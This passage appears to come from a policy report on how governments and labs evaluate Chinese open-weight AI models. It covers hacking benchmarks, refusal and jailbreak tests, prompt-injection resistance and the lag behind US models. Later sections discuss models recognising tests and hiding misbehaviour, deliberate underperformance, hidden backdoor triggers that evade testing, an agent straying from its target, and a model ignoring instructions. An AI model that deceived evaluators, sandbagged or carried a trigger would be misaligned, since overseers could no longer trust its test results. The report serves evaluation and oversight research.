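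To compare models overall, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) should solve it half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It then scales them so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

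On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. A single ability score can hide differences between skills, such as when a model is good at mathematics but poor at hacking, so CAISI also fitted a separate scale for hacking. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, both overall and in hacking.

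### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It was also fairly resistant when CAISI added public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model has up to 300 messages to turn a software flaw into an attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on whether a request is openly malicious, and most competent criminals don't need to reveal their purpose.

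In fairness to Z.ai, security researchers also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. A model that refused all exploit work could not help them do this.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, tested the same model and found even fewer refusals than CAISI did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. The two groups' hacking results are consistent if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's exploit work than CAISI's openly malicious requests.

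On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would count against GLM-5.2 even though it might well hinder an attacker. This makes the evidence on biology weaker than the evidence on hacking. The evidence on loss of control is weaker still, because none of these government assessments tested whether a Chinese model would deceive its evaluators or resist being shut down. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fangcun have done more work on this than the foreign governments have.

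GLM-5.2's best safety result was its resistance to hijacking. CAISI placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, so CAISI rightly said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust.

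A Chinese developer can evidently make an open-weight model resist this kind of attack. Resistance to hijacking is also one safety property that holds up reasonably well after the weights are published, because the person running the agent is usually the one a hijacking would harm and so has no reason to remove the protection.

### Which safeguards were on?

CAISI left refusal training on in every test but changed the closed American models' filters between tests:

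| Test | Closed American models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Refusal training on, filters off | Refusal training on, no filters |
| Safeguards | Refusal training on, filters on | Refusal training on, no filters |

Both choices are sensible. A filter that blocks half the tasks would prevent an ability test from measuring what a model can do. A safeguard test should reproduce the conditions a user would face, and users who download the weights face no filters.

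But the two kinds of test describe different versions of American models. The ability scores measure what GPT-5.5 could do for a government tester with filters off, while the public version keeps them on. Someone who wants to attack a company cannot use the unfiltered version, and may find a weaker Chinese model that never refuses more useful than a stronger American model that does. The American lead in ability is therefore only partly reassuring.

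The safeguard scores also reflect both a model's training and any filters running alongside it. If GPT-5.5 refuses a request that GLM-5.2 answers, OpenAI may have trained its model better, or its filter may have blocked a request the model would have answered. CAISI did not query Z.ai's own service, where Z.ai may run filters too, and it acknowledged that tests there might give different results. The comparison is therefore a fair guide for someone choosing which weights or service to use, but a less fair judgement of how carefully Z.ai protects its own customers.

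CAISI did not test versions with the refusal training removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated attack

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July and updated them in August. When the results were first published, Moonshot could in principle still have decided not to publish the weights.

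They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. They probably had less control over the model than CAISI had over GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own servers.

One test used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack in which each step depends on earlier ones. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5.

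Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the one success shows that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker with enough targets can tolerate many failures.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it contained a deliberate route to the target, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access, but they did not claim that it could break into a well-defended company.

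The other test was ExploitBench. In each of its 41 tasks, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

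Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for partial progress and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier assessment, so differences of a few points between reports may not be meaningful. The American average is harder to interpret because the institutes did not name the models, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier assessment, so the higher average probably reflects newer models or a change in the set-up.

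Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. It was weak at exploits because it lacked the ability, and a later model could overcome that.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain that weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training a model on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. This would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. But Moonshot may simply have chosen to spend its effort elsewhere, and the test results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. If The Decoder is right, American safeguards were slowing the spread of hacking ability to Chinese models, at least until a Chinese developer trained for it directly.

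### How many months behind?

The "lag" in these reports is the time between the release of an American model and the later release of a Chinese model with similar scores. UK AISI explains why the lag matters in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). New hacking abilities tend to appear first in closed models, so the lag is roughly the time defenders have to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the developer's controls.

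UK AISI tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

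The lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going for many steps. On one of these networks, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks to test on than individual tasks. It also could not tell whether models stopped because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

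Other measurements give a fairly similar range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a hacking index kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's August release GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

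| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Hacking, separate tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking, separate tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking, simulated network | Under 7 |
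| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

UK AISI, using different tasks, also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, which is an encouraging sign that CAISI's work is reliable. CAISI's estimate of the gap was no larger than UK AISI's, even though CAISI's political superiors may want to hear that America is far ahead.

UK AISI says the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. For example, a Chinese model that stays 200 points behind on a scale like CAISI's would see its lag fall from six months to three if the American frontier sped up from 400 points a year to 800. American models' hacking ability was rising quickly up to February 2026, so some of the narrowing may have come from American progress.

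A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than today's best models. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking, but those months included two of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

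The figures also leave out any unreleased Chinese models. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

The low prices of some Chinese models help attackers. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only on tasks the model can sometimes solve. In 2025, however, CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1.

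### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August

No government evaluator appears to have published results for GLM-5.3, so the evidence comes from Z.ai, its competitors and security companies. That evidence is more alarming than the results for GLM-5.2, but harder to compare.

Z.ai trained the model on hacking exercises in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lower.

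Anthropic has a commercial interest in the failings of a free competitor, but its capability figures put its own model only slightly ahead. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. If the result holds up, an open-weight model matched one of the spring's big jumps in exploit writing about four months later.

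That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag. In August, a lag of that length would put GLM-5.3 at the American level of January or February, which is where CAISI had placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Yet GLM-5.3 fully took over the target program in 4% of 100 tasks on an internal Anthropic benchmark where both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. A model trained especially for exploits may have caught up on exploits while remaining further behind in the rest of hacking. Success rates also depend on how the test is set up. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, a much lower rate than the 20 in 41 that UK AISI and CAISI reported for their unnamed American models.

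Anthropic also tested a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on two flaws that were already public. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Defenders normally count on a gap between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack, and results like this suggest they will have less time.

The security company Irregular had already tested GLM-5.2 and found, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that it did best on short technical tasks rather than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for new flaws. GLM-5.3 did better on the multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight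 model and compared it to a progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Irregular also found that many of these scores are affected by what a model remembers from its training. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change much easier to spot. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the code was in the model's training data, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen the same problem in closed models, so it doesn't favour Chinese models in particular. But a high score for finding flaws in well-known software may exaggerate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

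A later test avoided this problem by using purpose-built web applications with 14 hidden flaws each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November that the Israeli company A Security had run two Chinese models and five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI inside its own hacking system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, a difference of only one flaw in 14. The other closed models did worse.

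This does not overturn the government results, because A Security tested no Anthropic model, its system helped organise the attack, and finding flaws in a web application is easier than building a complete exploit for Chrome. But in this test of more ordinary hacking, the Chinese models did not visibly lag behind the American ones. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. It also strayed from its assigned target more often than the others, on at least 4.5% of leads. If a company were testing its own network, an agent that strayed could attack systems belonging to someone else.

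## Which safety claims can outsiders check without the developer's help?

A Security did not need permission from DeepSeek or Z.ai to run its hacking test, and CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. Both measured what a released model can do, and claims about that are the easiest safety claims to check. A downloaded copy of the model is much less useful for checking developers' claims about their filters, their training data and events inside the company.

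### What each claim requires

| Claim | What an outsider needs | Can outsiders check it for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Weights | Largely |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Weights or the hosted service | Yes, for the requests they try |
| Its refusal training is hard to remove | Weights | Yes |
| The company's filters stop what the model would answer | Hosted service | Partly |
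| The company kept dangerous material out of training | Training records | No, though they may find evidence against it |
| Unreleased models are under control | Access inside the company | No |
| No serious accident has happened | Internal logs | No, unless a victim speaks up |
| Nobody has stolen unreleased weights | A security inspection | No |

The first row includes the word "largely" because a tester can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but repeated failures may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough.

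The company's filters are harder to check than the model's refusals. Outsiders can test the filters by sending prompts to the hosted service, but the company could change them the next day. Outsiders also can't see how many abusive accounts the company has closed.

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to check the claims in the last four rows, whether the developer is Chinese or American. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and METR cover some of these claims. Published weights can't replace that cooperation, because they contain no record of what happened inside the company.

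### What published weights allow

For the claims in the first three rows, an outsider can examine a Chinese open-weight model more fully than a closed American one. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong protections and no planted route to the target. Both models took over the network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI ran them with their safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's help when a model is closed. Any competent laboratory could run the same kind of test on an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

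Weights have other advantages for a tester:

- The developer never sees the questions, so a private test stays private.
- The model does not change. A company can update a hosted model without telling anyone, but a downloaded file stays the same, and a buyer can confirm that it is the file the evaluator tested.
- The tester can read the model's internal states, and can train the model further to find out what it is capable of.

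Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, similarly told the Global Times that limited access to the internals of closed systems constrains independent researchers. Yet his own company tested DeepSeek through its public interface, perhaps because running a frontier model is expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Holding even the compressed version in memory takes about ten Nvidia H200 chips. In practice, only governments, companies and well-funded laboratories can check a model this large by running it themselves.

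Testers who rent a model from a hosting company avoid that expense, but the host can affect the result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that A Security switched hosts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash because its earlier runs had relied heavily on a fallback. In an audit of Kimi K3 for a little-known firm, Anzen Research, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. The results differed enough for him to conclude that single scores are too unstable to guide policy. But Moonshot's service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, and the other version had neither, so the audit can't show which difference mattered.

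### Closed Chinese models

Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but keeps its Max series on its own servers. Outsiders can do little more with a Max model than ask it questions.

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested several Chinese models with "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak prompt that has circulated for three years and tells a model to ignore its safety training. Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The result is good for Alibaba but modest, because an outside tester cannot tell whether the refusal came from Qwen3.6-Max or from a filter on Alibaba's servers. The tester also cannot find out what the model would do without its refusal training, which would matter a great deal if somebody stole the weights.

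Ordinary outsiders face the same limits with American closed models, but OpenAI exempts UK AISI from some of them. No foreign evaluator is known to have a similar arrangement with Alibaba. Alibaba's Max series is therefore harder to examine than DeepSeek's open models or OpenAI's closed ones, as are ByteDance's closed models.

Kimi K3 was briefly in this position too. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July, outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI tested it during this period.

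### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that an outsider can check a developer's capability claims with the weights alone. By DeepSeek's own benchmark figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. In tests run in April and published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

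CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. As it later did with GLM-5.2, it checked its set-up by reproducing a published score, in this case DeepSeek's on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's figure there was accurate, so the disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. These are seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
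|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
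| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |

In mathematics and science, V4 Pro really was level with Opus 4.6. It fell well behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. Two of the three use private questions, but V4 Pro also did badly on the third, a set of hacking puzzles from a public platform. So some of the gap probably reflects a real weakness at unfamiliar or many-step work, rather than familiarity with the public tests.

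A developer naturally reports the benchmarks its model does well on. CAISI says it committed to all its tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones V4 Pro did well on. It could also use PortBench without revealing the questions to DeepSeek, because they never passed through the company's servers. Testing one of Alibaba's Max models with PortBench would mean sending the questions to Alibaba.

DeepSeek's statements seem to have been more modest than its benchmark table. Neo Research put V4 Pro three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos in hacking, which The Next Web says was consistent with what DeepSeek said at the launch.

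### What a 460-point lead means

CAISI combined the results into one score per model, using the item-response method that it later applied to GLM-5.2. The method gives the probability of success as p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are therefore e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds and leaves only the difference in ability, so a single number can describe the gap between them on every task.

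On CAISI's scale, 400 points means ten times the odds. (Its report on V4 Pro says three times the odds for 200 points, which is the same scale with some rounding.) V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points gives

10^(460/400) ≈ 14,

so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 14 times as high. What this does to the chance of success depends on how hard the task is for V4 Pro:

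| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The gap matters most on tasks that are hard for V4 Pro but that it can sometimes do. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The ratio applies to single tasks, not whole benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2. If all the puzzles were equally hard, GPT-5.5 should have scored about 92%, but it scored 79%. We would expect some shortfall because both models solve the easy puzzles and neither solves the very hard ones, which brings their average scores closer together. But part of the shortfall may be because the statistical model behind the ratio fits badly.

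The main criticism of the method is that one score hides differences between skills, and it applies strongly here. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, so on mathematics alone it could appear to lag hardly at all, but it lost heavily on the hacking puzzles. The overall score depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. CAISI gave equal weight to five of them, and V4 Pro's results in two, hacking and abstract reasoning, each come from a single benchmark on which it did badly. Its hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of the puzzles and used the item-response model to estimate the rest.

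CAISI tests every model with the same agent software and limits on computation. This is fair in one sense, but a model trained to work with different software may underperform. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

Private tests also have a drawback. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI on those results, although CAISI declined to trust DeepSeek in the same way. Eight months is a reasonable summary of CAISI's results, but I would give more weight to the individual scores when assessing one particular danger.

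### The data that Moonshot says it removed

Moonshot made an unusual safety claim when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026) gives the fullest account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

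Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data. In its in-house test, an agent gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recent flaw, and three attempts to take control. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and removing data lowered it by 9.5.

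Even that ten-point difference is doubtful. ITHome lists scores on the same test for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (85.7%) and GLM-5.3 (57.1%). All five scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks. If so, the unrestricted version solved 19 and the released version 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. With so few tasks, the comparison hardly shows an effect, although Maier thinks it shows a measurable but limited one. The jump from Kimi K3's seven tasks is too large to be luck.

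Outsiders can now check some of this because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. An evaluator can measure how well the released model writes exploits and compare it with closed models. An evaluator could also retrain the model on hacking material to see how much training it takes to restore the lost ability.

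But outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's own comparison, because the unrestricted version is not public. They also can't confirm what was in the training data. If the model reproduces a particular exploit from memory, it was very probably trained on it, so outsiders might be able to prove that Moonshot missed something. If the model reproduces none, that proves little, because models don't retain most of their training text. The claim is also narrower than the headlines suggested. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was presumably still there when the filtering began.

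As of early December, no outside evaluator appears to have published a hacking test of K3.1 Pro. The outside evaluations that exist measure general usefulness. The Agent Arena ranking, based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, puts K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall. The model scores 47 on an index kept by the research firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

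The benchmark table in ITHome's article lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test on which UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32.2% in July. Different set-ups may account for some of the difference, but an increase this large should interest a government evaluator. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can check Moonshot's claim about K3.1 Pro's abilities, but so far nobody has done so in public.

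### Testing after the weights are out

An evaluator who relies on published weights can start only after the developer has released the model. CAISI's findings on V4 Pro came too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to release it, but they could help a company decide whether to use the model, or help defenders judge how soon to fix their systems. The Decoder reports that UK AISI describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

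The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot again left a gap with K3.1 Pro, releasing the weights 12 days after the launch. Such gaps give outsiders some chance to raise an alarm. But until the weights are released, evaluators can only query the company's service, so they can't run tests that need the weights, such as removing the refusal training.

### Models that recognise a test

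Evaluation awareness distorts some results even when the tester has the model's weights. Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. A badly behaved model might respond with blackmail or sabotage. Neo Research measured how often each model recognised the situation as a test and adjusted its answers.

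| Model | Evaluation-awareness score | Highest possible understatement of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% | About 5 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 1.2 times |

The last column shows a worst case. Suppose Kimi K2.6 misbehaves in 2% of all the scenarios, but never in the 60% it recognises as tests. Its misbehaviour rate in the other 40% is then 5%, or 2.5 times the measured rate. This calculation assumes that the recognised scenarios would otherwise prompt misbehaviour as often as the rest. The true distortion may be much smaller, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. DeepSeek V4 Pro did something like this. Its written reasoning identified the scenario as fictional, but the model did not consistently act on this, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning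 rather than honesty.

An American model has the highest score for evaluation awareness, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models. Clement Neo, a co-founder of the laboratory, told the South China Morning Post that Anthropic and other Western developers have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese developers have concentrated on capability. If he is right, the problem in China will get worse as the models improve, because stronger models tend to recognise tests more often.

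The distortion is greatest when the test measures how a model chooses to behave. A hacking test is less vulnerable, because a model that breaks into a server has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But a model could still distort the result by failing on purpose to look harmless.

Open weights should help with this problem. A tester can read the model's full reasoning, which some closed American services obscure, and look for remarks about being tested. Researchers could also search the model's internal states for a pattern associated with recognizing a test, then suppress it, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. They could then see how the model behaves when it is less likely to recognize a test. How well this works would depend on how closely the pattern they found matches that recognition.

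### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until it receives a particular input. It could, for example, write sound software but insert a security flaw when a user mentions a certain project. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Whether a tester would find such a trigger is a separate question from whether anyone has planted one in a Chinese model.

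Ordinary testing is good at ruling out common failures. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^10,000. This falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%.

But that figure holds only for prompts like the ones in the test, and whoever plants a trigger will choose something that ordinary prompts don't contain. If the trigger were one of the 100 million eight-digit numbers, testing 10,000 prompts, each with a different random number, would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A trigger of six chosen words would be practically impossible to guess. The evaluator could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.03% even if the model failed every time someone used the trigger.

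The same arithmetic applies to American models, and to triggers introduced through poisoned training data without the developer's knowledge. If the weights are published, researchers can look inside the model for unusual responses and search for triggers more efficiently than by guessing. They have a fair chance of finding a crude trigger, but no current method can show that a large model has none.

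Access to the training data would help more, because whoever planted the trigger probably taught it to the model with examples, and those examples might still be in the data. An evaluator needs the developer to provide that access. Users who can't wait for it can limit the damage by monitoring what a model does while it runs. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, recommends this for all AI systems because training alone cannot make them safe.

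## Does the Chinese state's power over developers add a risk?

A government can object to a product without showing that anything is wrong with it. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. Critics of Chinese AI similarly argue that, whatever a model's test results, the Chinese state can make its developer cooperate, decide what the developer discloses and shape what the model says.

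The comparison with Kaspersky fits a Chinese chatbot or API fairly well, because users' prompts go to the company's servers and the company can change the model at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because a model running on American hardware needn't send anything to China, and nobody in China can alter it after the download. The state could only have influenced what the developer trained into the model beforehand.

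People debating this question also tend to conflate three risks: propaganda, spying or sabotage against a model's users, and catastrophes such as a biological attack or an AI outside human control. Evidence for one of these risks is often poor evidence for another.

### What the laws require

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

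The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, though the agencies must first complete a "strict" approval procedure. Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a foreign prosecutor wanted DeepSeek's internal logs after an accident, DeepSeek would therefore need the Chinese government's approval to hand them over.

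Neither law mentions planting a backdoor, and lawyers disagree about how far the general duties reach. Murray Scot Tanner argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the intelligence law placed active duties on companies and citizens, whereas earlier security laws had been more defensive. In a declaration that Huawei submitted to American regulators in 2018, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun maintained that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to install spyware. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised that declaration in 2019, partly because the lawyers said little about whether the law restrains the Chinese state in practice. In 2024, Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center published *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why it Doesn't Matter*. He thinks that foreigners read too much into Article 7, but he too doubts that legal limits would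 protect a company under pressure.

The experts disagree more about the text of the law than about what would happen if the Ministry of State Security asked a company for help. American law can also compel companies to hand over data, including data they store abroad. The main difference is that an American company can contest an order before an independent court, and sometimes in public, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone.

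These duties matter most to people who use a Chinese company's own service. The House Select Committee on the CCP alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This alleged espionage doesn't affect someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a private server.

### Political content

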